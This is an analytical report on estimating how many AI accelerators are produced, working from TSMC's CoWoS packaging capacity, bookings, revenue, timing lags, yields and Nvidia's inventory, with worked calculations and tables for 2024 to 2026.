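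Epoch AI uses a capacity of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers per month for the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025. The low ends of these ranges give 600,000 wafers for 2025 and the high ends give 690,000, or about 7% either side of the central figure.

The assumption of steady growth can matter more. If TSMC had added no capacity until July 2025 and then grown steadily to 70,000 by December, the total would have been about 548,000. If it had reached 70,000 by the end of June and stayed there, the total would have been about 743,000. Both paths start and end at the same capacity as the central estimate, but their totals differ from its total by 15%. Dates for new plants and tool deliveries can narrow this range, although a plant usually opens before it reaches full output.

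Some sources give annual capacity instead, and dividing it by 12 produces an average monthly rate, not a year-end rate. Commercial Times reported in April 2026 that institutional investors expected TSMC's capacity to be about 1.3 million "units" in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, or averages of about 108,000 and 167,000 per month. The 2026 average is consistent with a forecast of 130,000 per month for the end of that year, since the average should be lower than the year-end rate when capacity is growing. The 2027 figure closely matches the other forecasts, as steady growth from 130,000 to 200,000 per month during 2027 gives 1.98 million wafers.

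The word "units" in that report almost certainly means wafers. If it meant finished accelerators, 1.3 million units at 16 per wafer would require only about 81,000 wafers, less than one month of TSMC's capacity in late 2026.

### Orders, bookings and the January 2025 reports

Capacity is what the installed lines could process. A booking is a customer's claim on that capacity, often for a future period, and customers can book more than TSMC can make. They can also cancel orders or move them between products.

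On the July 2026 call, Wei explained the problem with adding bookings together. Each customer tries to give TSMC an honest forecast, he said, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth", because every chief executive is aggressive. Several of them may be planning to win the same business. TSMC therefore uses its own judgment to reduce the total, and checks the progress of data centers to make sure its chips will not end up in storage.

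An outside analyst who adds up customers' bookings gets the unreduced total. If customers ask for 1.4 million wafers in a year in which TSMC can process 1.2 million, the larger number is useful for judging the shortage, but TSMC can't produce more than the smaller one. Unreduced bookings could also distort the forecast in Economic Daily News that the supply gap would narrow from 20% to 10% during 2026, because the size of the gap depends on how much of the requested demand is real.

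A dispute about Nvidia's orders in January 2025 showed how a change in bookings can distort a capacity estimate. Analysts at the bank Nomura wrote that Nvidia was sharply reducing its CoWoS-S orders for the year, and press reports put the cut as high as 80%. Some investors took this as a sign that demand for AI accelerators was weakening. On TSMC's January 16 earnings call, Wei dismissed the reports as a rumor and said TSMC was still adding capacity to meet demand. Huang said the same day that Nvidia was moving from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L as Blackwell replaced Hopper, and that it needed more packaging capacity overall.

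Both companies had an interest in reassuring investors, so their statements alone are not conclusive. Later evidence supports them on the total, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's use of packaging wafers roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. The reports may still have been right about CoWoS-S, because Epoch AI notes industry reports that stocks of it built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply.

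The mistake was to treat a cut in one version as a cut in the total. If a designer gives up 20,000 CoWoS-S wafers per month and takes 25,000 more CoWoS-L wafers, its total rises by 5,000. An analyst who recorded only the first change would understate the total by 25,000 wafers per month. TSMC can also reduce CoWoS-S capacity by converting lines to CoWoS-L. Output may dip during the conversion, but the lines still belong in the total.

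### How full the lines were

The 2025 figure of 645,000 wafers is how many TSMC could have processed, not how many went into accelerators. TSMC's public remarks on utilization help little because they cover the whole company. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), management said higher utilization helped raise gross margin to 62.3%, but chip factories affect that margin far more than packaging lines do.

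Epoch AI estimates the share of CoWoS capacity that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used together. It was 98% in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Applying these shares to a steady rise in capacity from 37,500 to 70,000 gives approximate wafer counts:

| Quarter of 2025 | Capacity, wafers | Share used by the four designers | Wafers used |
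|---|---|---|---|
| First | 125,000 | 99% | 123,000 |
| Second | 149,000 | 83% | 124,000 |
| Third | 173,000 | 86% | 149,000 |
| Fourth | 198,000 | 84% | 166,000 |
| Year | 645,000 | 87% | 562,000 |

The share of capacity used by the four designers fell from 99% to 83% between the first and second quarters because capacity grew by about 24,000 wafers while the number of wafers they used hardly changed. In the second half, both capacity and use increased.

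Both the wafers used and the capacity are estimates, so these percentages don't measure how busy TSMC's lines were. The remaining 13% for the year, or 83,000 wafers, includes wafers for other customers, any idle time, and any error in either estimate. An 84% share is therefore possible even if every line was running at full speed.

The first-quarter figure, by contrast, seems to leave too few wafers for other customers. Only about 1,000 remain, although Broadcom was making custom chips for companies besides Google. Capacity may have been somewhat higher than Epoch AI assumed, the four designers may have used fewer wafers than estimated, or the assumed lag may have put some of their use in the wrong quarter.

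The later percentages are just as sensitive to the assumed growth path. If TSMC's capacity in the second quarter was 10% lower than in the table, the same 124,000 wafers would be 92% of capacity instead of 83%. Such an overestimate of capacity could explain part of the conflict between Epoch AI's estimates and Wei's repeated statements that CoWoS was sold out through 2025. The difference between CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L could explain another part, since a customer who needs CoWoS-L cannot use spare CoWoS-S lines until TSMC converts them.

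For annual estimates, 87% is a reasonable starting point for the share used by the four largest US designers, but the result will still be wrong if the capacity figure is wrong. An analyst who multiplied year-end monthly capacity by 12 and assigned all of it to these four designers would estimate that they used 840,000 wafers in 2025, about 50% more than the 562,000 in the table, before any allowance for yield.

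### Checking wafers against packaging revenue

TSMC's packaging revenue offers a check that doesn't depend on tool orders or floor space. Dividing that revenue by a price per wafer gives the number of wafers customers paid for. Both the revenue and the price are uncertain, and the revenue includes more than CoWoS.

Commercial Times reported that advanced packaging provided about 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. Total revenue was about $122 billion, so packaging brought in roughly $12.2 billion. The newspaper's sources put the price of a CoWoS wafer at around $10,000, while Epoch AI assumes $12,000 for CoWoS-S and $17,000 for CoWoS-L. If 60% of the wafers were CoWoS-L, Epoch AI's prices would average $15,000.

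| Price per wafer | Wafers if all $12.2 billion came from CoWoS |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,220,000 |
| $12,000 | 1,017,000 |
| $15,000 | 813,000 |
| $17,000 | 718,000 |

Every result is higher than the 645,000 wafers that TSMC could have processed. The main reason is probably that the $12.2 billion also covers other products. TSMC packages phone processors with a method called InFO, which does not use a CoWoS interposer, and stacks dies with another called SoIC. CoWoS revenue itself includes products other than accelerators, such as network chips. When an OSAT does the final stage, part of the money for the finished package goes to the OSAT and does not appear in TSMC's accounts.

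Dividing $12.2 billion by the mistaken total of 840,000 wafers gives about $14,500 per wafer, which happens to fall well within the range of Epoch AI's two prices. An analyst could take that as confirmation, but two errors are offsetting each other. The wafer total is too high because it uses the year-end rate, and the revenue is too high because it includes other packaging.

TSMC's total packaging revenue works better as a ceiling on CoWoS revenue. At $15,000 per wafer, the 562,000 wafers used by the four designers would have brought in $8.4 billion, and full use of 645,000 wafers $9.7 billion. Either figure leaves a plausible amount for other packaging, between $2.5 billion and $3.8 billion. At the same price, 840,000 wafers would have brought in $12.6 billion, which exceeds TSMC's entire packaging revenue.

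The same calculation for 2024 gives some support. Commercial Times put packaging at 7% to 9% of revenue that year, about $6.3 billion to $8.1 billion. If capacity grew steadily from 14,500 to 37,500 wafers per month, it would total 312,000 wafers for the year. Most were CoWoS-S, so we can price them at $12,000 each, which gives $3.7 billion. The remaining $2.6 billion to $4.4 billion is similar to the remainder for 2025, as expected if revenue from phone packaging changed little while CoWoS grew.

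However, the check is too imprecise to distinguish between close estimates. At the newspaper's price of $10,000, even 840,000 wafers would bring in only $8.4 billion, which is under the ceiling, so the check would miss the year-end error. If packaging was 8% of revenue instead of 10%, the total would fall to $9.8 billion, about the same as the value of 645,000 wafers at $15,000 each. That would leave almost nothing for phone processors, suggesting that the lines were less full or the average price was lower than assumed.

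Prices also have to match the year. If TSMC made the increase considered in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* and an analyst kept using the old prices in later estimates, the revenue method would overestimate the number of wafers by 20%.

### A working figure for 2026

The most defensible starting point for counting accelerators packaged in 2026 is TSMC's own capacity, which rises from about 70,000 wafers per month to about 130,000, for a total of 1.2 million wafers over the year. If capacity starts at 65,000 to 75,000 and ends at 120,000 to 140,000, the total is between 1.11 million and 1.29 million. The investors' forecast of 1.3 million is just above that range, perhaps because they expected faster growth early in the year.

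How much of this went to accelerators is less certain. Applying the 87% estimate for 2025 would give the four designers about 1.04 million wafers. Their share may have been higher in 2026, given Wei's comments in July. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that CoWoS was still in short supply in the third quarter, but tight supply doesn't guarantee the four a larger share, because CPUs and network chips also use CoWoS capacity.

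Growth in the wafer total doesn't translate directly into growth in accelerators either, because packages are getting larger. TSMC now makes packages about five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and it is developing versions nine and 14 times that area. If a new product needs twice the interposer area of its predecessor, TSMC has to process roughly twice as many wafers to make the same number of accelerators.

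## Matching packaging dates to shipment dates

If TSMC processes about 1.2 million CoWoS wafers in 2026, some of the resulting accelerators will reach buyers only in 2027. Similarly, many of the accelerators that designers sold in January 2026 were packaged in 2025. When output is growing, more packaged accelerators are awaiting sale at the end of a year than at the start, so a count by packaging date is higher than a count by sale date. To compare wafers with revenue, an analyst has to shift one of them in time.

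### Eight weeks from packaging to sale

Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its designer sells it, with a range of six to ten weeks, and that memory is used at the same time. It assumes that TSMC completes the processor wafer ten weeks before the sale. This leaves about two weeks for testing the wafer and cutting it into dies, which Epoch AI expects to take one to four weeks.

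Companies report revenue by quarter, so Epoch AI converts the lag into a split between quarters. A quarter has 13 weeks. With an eight-week lag, chips sold in the first eight weeks entered packaging in the previous quarter, and chips sold in the last five entered it in the same quarter. This puts 8/13, or 62%, of the packaging in the previous quarter, which Epoch AI rounds up to two thirds. If a designer sells 900,000 accelerators between April and June, Epoch AI assigns the packaging of 600,000 to the quarter between January and March and the packaging of 300,000 to the quarter between April and June. For processor wafers, the split is 77% in the previous quarter and 23% in the same quarter.

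Epoch AI's eight-week lag starts when a chip enters the packaging line, because that is when the chip begins to occupy capacity. Epoch AI estimates that packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks, so the lag leaves almost no time for a finished chip to wait for a buyer. An analyst who counts packages as they leave the line needs a much shorter lag, because using the full eight weeks would count the production time twice.

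### The size of the error

Suppose packaging output grows at a steady rate *g* per quarter. Over 13 weeks it rises by a factor of 1 + *g*, and over eight weeks by a factor of (1 + *g*)^(8/13). The chips sold in any week are those that entered packaging eight weeks earlier, when output was lower by that factor. Treating the packaging date as the sale date therefore overstates sales by:

overstatement = (1 + *g*)^(8/13) − 1

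| Growth per quarter | Six-week lag | Eight-week lag | Ten-week lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 8.8% | 11.9% | 15.1% |
| 50% | 20.6% | 28.3% | 36.6% |

Growth of 20% in a quarter is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers used about 20% more packaging wafers in the third quarter of 2025 than in the second. Their use barely changed between the first and second quarters, so the error for that period would have been close to zero.

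For a product in decline, the error has the opposite sign. If packaging of an older chip falls by 20% a quarter, a count by packaging date is about 13% too low. During a change of generation, an analyst who ignores the lag will overcount the new chip and undercount the old one, and the total may look right because the two errors offset each other.

### Annual totals

An eight-week lag might seem less important in a 52-week total, but under steady growth it matters just as much. If every quarter's count is 12% too high, so is their sum. In units, the error for a year is the difference between two short periods:

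annual error = packages started in the last eight weeks of this year − packages started in the last eight weeks of last year

The error shrinks when those two numbers are close, which happens when growth slows. Suppose output was 1,000,000 packages in the last quarter of one year, then rose to 1,200,000 per quarter and stayed there. In the first quarter of the new year the designer sells about 1,077,000, so the packaging count is 11% too high. The count is correct in the other three quarters. Over the whole year the designer packages 4.8 million and sells 4.68 million, so the annual count is 2.6% too high.

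Growth in 2025 was too steady for this to help much. Moving the window for TSMC's capacity eight weeks earlier, to early November 2024 through early November 2025, lowers the total from 645,000 wafers to about 586,000. Using the calendar-year total to estimate 2025 sales would overstate them by 10%, before any other error. For 2026, the same correction lowers the total from 1.2 million wafers to about 1.09 million.

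### Epoch AI's two treatments of the lag

Epoch AI has published two sets of supply shares for 2025 that handle timing differently. Its quarterly dataset moves each chip's demand for parts back to the quarter in which the designer used them. A separate Epoch AI analysis of the whole year keeps the chips' dates unchanged and shifts the supply window earlier.

| | Quarterly dataset | Annual analysis |
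|---|---|---|
| Processor wafer to sale | 10 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Packaging to sale | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Supply of processor wafers | About 3.8 million | 3.2–3.5 million |
| Four designers' share | About 10% | About 12% |
| CoWoS supply | About 645,000 wafers | 580,000–625,000 wafers |
| Four designers' share | About 87% | Over 90% |
| HBM supply | $35 billion | $31.6 billion |
| Four designers' share | About 90% | Over 90% |

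Much of the disagreement over processor wafers disappears when we convert the shares back into wafers. Ten percent of 3.8 million is 380,000, and 12% of 3.35 million, the middle of the other range, is about 400,000. These counts differ by only about 5%, compared with 20% for the shares, and rounding could explain the remaining difference.

Epoch AI's annual analysis and quarterly dataset both use an eight-week lag, so the length of the lag can't explain the difference in their CoWoS shares. One shifts supply and the other shifts demand, which changes the denominator. Epoch AI also changed how it handles unsold chips. The annual analysis treats half of Nvidia's and AMD's partly made chips as already packaged. The quarterly dataset uses a central value of 70% for Nvidia and leaves out AMD's partly made chips, because its estimate of AMD's sales in the next quarter includes most of them.

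For processor wafers, a ten-week lag matches TSMC's accounts better than a 16-week lag, because TSMC reports revenue from wafers it has shipped and both treatments use that revenue to estimate supply. The annual analysis dates the dies to their fabrication, roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, rather than to the wafer's shipment. At 20% growth per quarter, using 16 weeks instead of 10 raises the correction from 15% to 25%.

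An analyst can use either treatment but shouldn't combine them. Nvidia's 377,000 packaging wafers are about 59% of supply in the quarterly dataset. Dividing them by the supply in the annual analysis would give 60% to 65%, but the share would be higher only because the two sources use different calendars.

### Fiscal calendars

The companies' fiscal quarters also differ. AMD's fiscal year ends in late December, close to the end of the calendar year, Nvidia's in late January, and Broadcom's around the start of November. For example, TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #NVL72* reproduces an Nvidia announcement for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on April 27, 2025.

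A fiscal quarter that closes later includes more sales of the chips packaged in the calendar quarter before it, which partly corrects for the lag between packaging and shipment. The table compares packaging in October–December 2025 with the nearest quarter of each company's accounts.

| Company | End of the nearest quarter | Lag still to correct | Error at 20% growth if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
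| AMD | Late December 2025 | 8 weeks | 12% |
| Nvidia | Late January 2026 | About 4 weeks | 6% |
| Broadcom | About February 1, 2026 | 3 to 4 weeks | 5% |

Applying the full eight-week lag to Nvidia's fiscal quarters without first aligning them with calendar quarters would overcorrect by about four weeks. Epoch AI avoids this by spreading Nvidia's sales across calendar quarters before it applies the lag.

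Year labels can cause a much larger error. Nvidia's fiscal 2025 ended in January 2025, so it fell almost entirely in calendar 2024. Revenue from computing products was $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and about $162.3 billion in fiscal 2026, which covers most of calendar 2025. An analyst who compared calendar 2025 packaging with fiscal 2025 revenue would therefore use a figure 37% too low. Broadcom's fiscal years are much closer to calendar years, but its fiscal 2024 still includes the last two months of 2023 and leaves out the last two of 2024.

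### The GB200 racks

Nvidia's sale comes eight weeks after packaging. The step after the sale took far longer for the GB200 NVL72 rack in late 2024 and early 2025.

Production of the chips themselves started late. In September 2024, Morgan Stanley forecast 450,000 Blackwell chips for the fourth quarter, despite a design flaw that had lowered yields (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expected to produce 450,000 Blackwell AI GPUs in Q4*, 2024). Nvidia fixed the flaw by changing the photomask, the template for printing the chip (Wccftech, 2024). By October 8, the bank's checks with companies that test the chips pointed to 250,000 to 300,000 that quarter and 750,000 to 800,000 the next, for a total of about 1.0 to 1.1 million packages by the end of March 2025 (Newsquawk, *Morgan Stanley constructive on Nvidia (NVDA)*, 2024).

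Few of the chips produced in the first quarter of 2025 were in finished racks by the end of March. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 AI server shipments* (2025) reported an unnamed US broker's estimate that Taiwanese assemblers had shipped about 1,000 racks in the first quarter and 1,500 in April. The first-quarter racks held about 72,000 packages, less than a tenth of the chip output that Morgan Stanley had forecast for the same period. TweakTown got the broker's estimate from a social media post, but it is consistent with reports of when shipments began.

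Heat was one of the main obstacles to shipping the racks. TrendForce put the rack's power at 140 kilowatts, more than air cooling can handle. It judged chip production to be largely on schedule but expected peak rack shipments to slip to the second or third quarter of 2025. DatacenterDynamics described a report in The Information that chips overheated when Nvidia linked so many in one rack, which led to design changes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* (2025) cites the Financial Times on other problems, including leaks in the liquid cooling, software bugs and faulty connections between chips. Suppliers said shipments had started at the end of the first quarter.

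Rack forecasts fell as the start of mass production was pushed back. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo traced four successive start dates, from September 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. In Longport's *Tianfeng Securities Guo Mingqi* (2025), Kuo expected 25,000 to 35,000 racks in 2025, down from 50,000 to 80,000 in the market's most optimistic forecasts.

Later estimates supported the lower range. In December 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated 27,300 racks for the year, including about 5,500 in November, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025). By May 2026, the bank had raised its total for 2025 to about 29,000 (Kao, Shih and Yen, *GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in April 2026*, 2026). These later figures include GB300 racks, which use the newer B300 chip. The June and July figures below come from Morgan Stanley's *Why did GB200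 NVL72 rack shipments fall in July?* (2025) and cover only the three largest assemblers.

| Period | Racks shipped | Packages in them |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 1,000 | 72,000 |
| April 2025 | 1,500 | 108,000 |
| June 2025 | 2,500 | 180,000 |
| July 2025 | 2,000 | 144,000 |
| November 2025 | 5,500 | 396,000 |
| April 2026 | 8,300 | 598,000 |

Kao and colleagues warn that even these counts probably exceed the number of racks that end customers received. For Wistron, one of the assemblers, they count computing trays as equivalent to racks and leave out the time needed to assemble and test the full rack.

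Rack figures are a poor guide to chip production in the short run. Epoch AI's estimates show packaging use rising in the quarter that included July, but an analyst who inferred chip output from the July rack figure would have concluded that output had fallen by 20% in a month.

### When Nvidia booked the sale

John Vinh, an analyst at KeyBanc, thought that cloud companies were financing the stock held by contract assemblers, so Nvidia could record a sale when it shipped to the assembler, before the racks were built. Saleem quotes this as Vinh's belief in *Here Is What Wall Street Analysts Are Forecasting About NVIDIA’s GB200*, and Nvidia had not confirmed it.

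The accounts support Vinh. Blackwell revenue was $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Figures from Epoch AI imply roughly $25 billion in the next quarter, when Blackwell made up nearly 70% of computing revenue of about $35 billion. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $33,000 to $42,000 per package, the combined $36 billion comes to about 860,000 to 1.1 million packages sold by April 27. The 2,500 racks shipped by the end of April held 180,000 packages, or about a fifth of that total.

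Some of the other packages went into smaller servers that don't need the rack. According to Vinh, customers postponed GB200 orders and bought eight-chip B200 servers to fill the gap, although SemiAnalysis had expected Nvidia to almost entirely cancel the smaller servers to concentrate on racks. The 680,000 to 910,000 packages outside finished racks are therefore an upper limit on how many were waiting at assemblers.

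Another Morgan Stanley series, reported second-hand by Ullah, points the same way. It lists 400 Blackwell units tested in the last quarter of 2024 and 363 booked as revenue. Ullah doesn't state the unit, but thousands would fit, because $11 billion in revenue divided by 363,000 packages is about $30,000 each. If so, Nvidia recorded revenue for about nine packages for every ten tested, in a quarter when assemblers shipped almost no racks.

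By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell packages outside China, still far more than had shipped in racks. If December's rack shipments matched November's, Morgan Stanley's annual figure implies that about 16,300 racks, containing 1.2 million packages, shipped through October. The eight-week lag is therefore suitable for comparing packaging with Nvidia's revenue, but using it to estimate when working racks arrived would give dates that are much too early.

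### Sold but not switched on

Tristan Gerra of the investment bank Baird said that electricity and space in data centers constrained the GB200 early on, as did problems with the rack itself.

By late 2025, Microsoft's main difficulty was installing the chips it already had. On a podcast quoted by TechRadar, chief executive Satya Nadella said that the company had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He blamed a shortage of "warm shells", meaning buildings ready to take the hardware, rather than a shortage of chips. He gave no number, so the remark is evidence of a gap between delivery and installation but not of its size.

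Evidence from Amazon allows a rough estimate. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal emails, obtained by Business Insider, about a process called Early Rack Receipt. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion a month afterward. Some racks went into warehouses because the intended sites lacked the power to run them, and one team complained that it had no clear forecast of when Amazon would install them.

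Epoch AI collected prices for GB300 racks of about $3 million to $4 million. At those prices, $3 billion a month buys 750 to 1,000 racks, which hold 54,000 to 72,000 accelerators. That is around a tenth of the industry's rack output in April 2026. It is also the most Amazon could have been adding to storage each month, since some racks may have gone straight to working sites and the emails, as reported, don't include that share. An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice".

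Amazon used to take ownership of a rack only when the finished rack reached a data center, so its spending on racks was a fair guide to deliveries. Under the new process, Early Rack Receipt, the spending comes earlier but the installation date stays the same. Estimates that still use rack spending to measure deliveries will count too many accelerators at Amazon's sites.

The lag formula can also cover installation. If installation comes 13 weeks after Nvidia's sale, the full lag from packaging is 21 weeks. At 20% growth per quarter, packaging output would exceed installations by 34% and sales by 12%. The 13 weeks are only an illustration, because the delay depends on the buyer and the site.

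Productive use can come later still. Microsoft had its first GB200 rack running in October 2024, but OpenAI did not release a model trained even partly on such racks until December 2025 (Lockwood, *GTC 2026 recap*, 2026). That 14-month gap includes the training itself and the wait for enough racks, so it is far too long to use as an installation lag.

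## Accounting for failed, reworked and unsold chips

Shifting the dates to line up packaging with sales assumes that a customer eventually buys every package TSMC starts. Some packages fail in production, and others work but stay in a warehouse, occasionally for good. If an analyst ignores either group, the wafer count will look too high compared with the sales count.

### What a failed package takes with it

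TSMC tests processor dies before packaging and discards the bad ones. When a package fails after bonding, the good dies and memory in it are usually lost too, so Epoch AI divides by packaging yield when it estimates how much memory and how many processor and packaging wafers a designer used.

Epoch AI assumes yields of 95–99% for CoWoS-S, a mature process. CoWoS-L yields started lower and improved through 2025, but Epoch AI still models them below CoWoS-S yields because the process is newer and more complex. A working range of 90–97% for CoWoS-L in 2025 would be consistent with this, although the range is a judgment rather than a measurement.

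CoWoS yields seem to have been high by 2026, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026), which covered TSMC's technology forum in Hsinchu on May 14. But a single figure for CoWoS can hide a lower yield on a new product, and it may apply to only one stage. If three successive stages each have a 98% yield, only about 94% of packages survive all three.

The table compares yields of 98% and 90% on a million Blackwell package starts, with two dies and eight memory stacks in each package.

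| | 98% yield | 90% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Working packages | 980,000 | 900,000 |
| Scrapped packages | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Processor dies lost | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Memory stacks lost | 160,000 | 800,000 |

An analyst who assumed a 98% yield when the true yield was 90% would count 80,000 packages too many, an error of about 9%. Using year-end capacity for a whole year produces a much larger error of 30%. Yield is one of the safer inputs for a mature product, but it matters most in the first few quarters of a new design, when outsiders know least about it.

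A flaw lowered Blackwell yields in 2024 before Nvidia changed the photomask to fix it. That August, Nvidia told investors that provisions for low-yielding Blackwell material had reduced its gross margin. A provision is a charge for inventory that a company no longer expects to sell for at least what it cost. Nvidia's inventory provisions for all products came to $876 million in the nine months to October 2024, according to Game Industry Library's summary of a later filing.

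An analyst can't work out from this sum how many Blackwell packages failed, because part of it was for other products and "material" can mean bare dies, which cost far less than a package and had used no packaging capacity. If the whole sum had been for completed packages costing $5,000 to $7,000 each, it would cover 125,000 to 175,000 of them.

Another mistake is to apply the yield of the processor dies to the packages. At 16 packages per wafer and a 98% packaging yield, 10,000 packaging wafers produce about 157,000 accelerators. Also multiplying by a 70% die yield would wrongly reduce the estimate to about 110,000, because the bad dies never reached the packaging line. Die yield belongs in an estimate that starts from processor wafers.

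### Repairs and repeat tests

Manufacturers can repair some faults, and the options improve as the product gets larger. Inside a package, resin seals the thousands of tiny connections under the dies and memory, so replacing one memory stack is rarely practical. The manufacturer can sometimes redo the solder balls under the package, switch to spare circuits in the memory, or disable a faulty part of the processor and sell the chip as a lower model.

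A technician can repair a board by replacing a power component or connector, or by removing the whole package and soldering on another. Most rack faults are outside the accelerators, so a rack can fail its tests several times without any accelerators being lost. For example, the leaks and bad connections that delayed the GB200 racks required new hoses, cables or trays.

Rework affects a count when the analyst measures throughput instead of finished units. TSMC's chief executive said in July 2026 that testers had become a bottleneck, so an analyst might estimate output from the number of testers and the time each test takes. That estimate will be too high if it ignores packages that fail and are tested again, because each one uses a tester twice.

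Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 final tests in a quarter. One package in ten fails the first time, the company retests every failure, and half pass on the retest. The tests cover about 909,000 different packages, of which about 864,000 work. Counting each test as an accelerator gives a total 16% too high. The error is larger if each package normally goes through two or three tests.

In this example, the yield is 90% before rework and 95% after. A published yield could be either. If it is the figure after rework, adding an allowance for repaired units would count them twice.

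Rack assemblers' figures can have the same problem. A tray returned from a data center for repair may appear in shipments again when it leaves the factory. A replacement accelerator is a newly made package, so it counts toward production, but it doesn't add to the number of chips running because it takes the place of one that failed.

There is little public evidence on failed, reworked and unsold chips. Chip designers and packaging companies don't publish retest rates or scrap by product, and press reports seldom specify which production stage a yield covers or whether it includes repaired units. The practical approach is to count the units that leave the last step, by serial number if possible, and to put a range of a few percentage points around the packaging yield.

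### From inventory dollars to chips

Working chips that nobody has bought appear on the designer's balance sheet. The balance is in dollars and covers the whole company, so converting it into accelerators takes several steps:

1. Multiply by the accelerators' share of inventory.
2. Separate raw materials, work in process and finished goods.
3. Divide each part by what a unit costs at that stage.

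Nvidia's inventory at the end of January 2026 was $21.4 billion, with $3.8 billion in raw materials, $8.8 billion in work in process and $8.8 billion in finished goods. Epoch AI assumes that data-center GPUs account for 70–80% of this inventory, based on their share of revenue. The rest includes networking equipment and gaming products.

Epoch AI puts the H200's bill of materials at $3,480 per chip. A B300 has twice as many processor dies and about twice as much memory, so doubling that figure gives a rough working cost of $7,000 for a recent Blackwell package.

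Finished goods are the easiest to convert into unit counts. If accelerators make up 75% of the $8.8 billion, they account for $6.6 billion. About $2.4 billion of this is the roughly 700,000 H200s that Reuters reported in stock. At $7,000 each, the other $4.2 billion represents about 600,000 Blackwell packages, for a total of 1.3 million units. Treating the entire $6.6 billion as Blackwell packages would give only 940,000.

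Work in process contains chips at different stages. Epoch AI estimates from the time each stage takes that about 70% of the units have reached the packaging line, with a range of 55–82%.

That 70% is a share of units and not of dollars. A pair of bare dies might cost $1,000, while a unit that already has its memory is close to the full $7,000. The average is then $5,200:

0.7 × $7,000 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $5,200

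Dividing $6.6 billion by $5,200 gives 1.27 million units, about 890,000 of them in packaging or beyond. Taking 70% of the dollars and dividing by $7,000 would give 660,000, which is 26% too low.

Raw materials have not yet gone into packages, so they add none to the count, but the HBM among them matters in an estimate of HBM use. Epoch AI assumes that HBM makes up about half of the accelerators' share of these materials, or roughly $1.4 billion in January 2026.

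| Category | Balance | Accelerators' share at 75% | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $2.9 billion | 0 |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | $6.6 billion | 890,000, unfinished |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | $6.6 billion | 1.3 million |
| Total | $21.4 billion | $16.1 billion | 2.2 million |

The right row depends on what is being counted. A count of completed packages should include the 1.3 million, while a count of packages that used CoWoS capacity should include all 2.2 million.

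Raising the accelerators' share from 70% to 80% increases the total from about 2.1 million to 2.3 million. Lowering the cost of a Blackwell package to $6,000 raises the total to 2.4 million. The total could be too high, since Nvidia sells many accelerators on modules or in racks. If some finished goods include CPUs, boards and cooling parts, each accelerator in the warehouse accounts for more than $7,000 of the balance.

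Dividing by the selling price instead of the cost has a much larger effect than these uncertainties. At $37,500 per package, the middle of Epoch AI's range for Blackwell selling prices, $21.4 billion would equal 570,000 chips. That is about a quarter of the estimate in the table, even though the $21.4 billion includes raw materials and products that aren't accelerators.

Nvidia's balance is from late January, so Epoch AI's estimate for the last quarter of 2025 includes some parts that Nvidia used in the first weeks of 2026. Epoch AI accepts this and notes that the estimate may be too high.

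### Nvidia's inventory through October 2026

Nvidia's inventory kept growing after January, and the company reported $25.8 billion in April 2026. Inventory reached $31.6 billion by July, according to *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026), and $39.7 billion by October, according to *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (Insider, 2026). The October figure is 86% higher than January's, but this increase doesn't measure growth in the number of unsold accelerators, because the contents of the inventory had also changed.

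Hsiao reports that work in process and raw materials made up 78% of the July 2026 balance, compared with 42% a year earlier. Applying those shares to the totals gives:

| Date | Total | Finished goods | Work in process and raw materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $15.0 billion | $8.7 billion | $6.3 billion |
| January 2026 | $21.4 billion | $8.8 billion | $12.6 billion |
| July 2026 | $31.6 billion | $7.0 billion | $24.6 billion |

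Between January and July, total inventory rose by $10.2 billion while finished goods fell by $1.8 billion. Hsiao attributes this shift to Nvidia securing scarce memory well before it increased production of Vera Rubin. At $7,000 per package, the $12 billion rise in the other two inventory categories would add about 1.3 million accelerators to the estimate, but many of these may have existed only as memory chips.

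If finished goods were still 22% of inventory in October, they were worth about $8.7 billion, including $6.5 billion of accelerators. The cost per chip is harder to estimate for October because memory prices had risen and Rubin was replacing Blackwell. The accelerator inventory would represent about 940,000 finished packages at $7,000 each, or 550,000 at an illustrative $12,000. An analyst who kept using the January cost would mistake a rise in the cost per chip for a rise in the number of chips.

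Purchase commitments are larger still, but they don't belong in the count because they are contracts to buy something later, often before the supplier has made it. In January 2026, Nvidia listed $95.2 billion of supply-related commitments separately from its inventory. By October they had reached $390 billion, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Insider attributes the increase mainly to long-term memory contracts.

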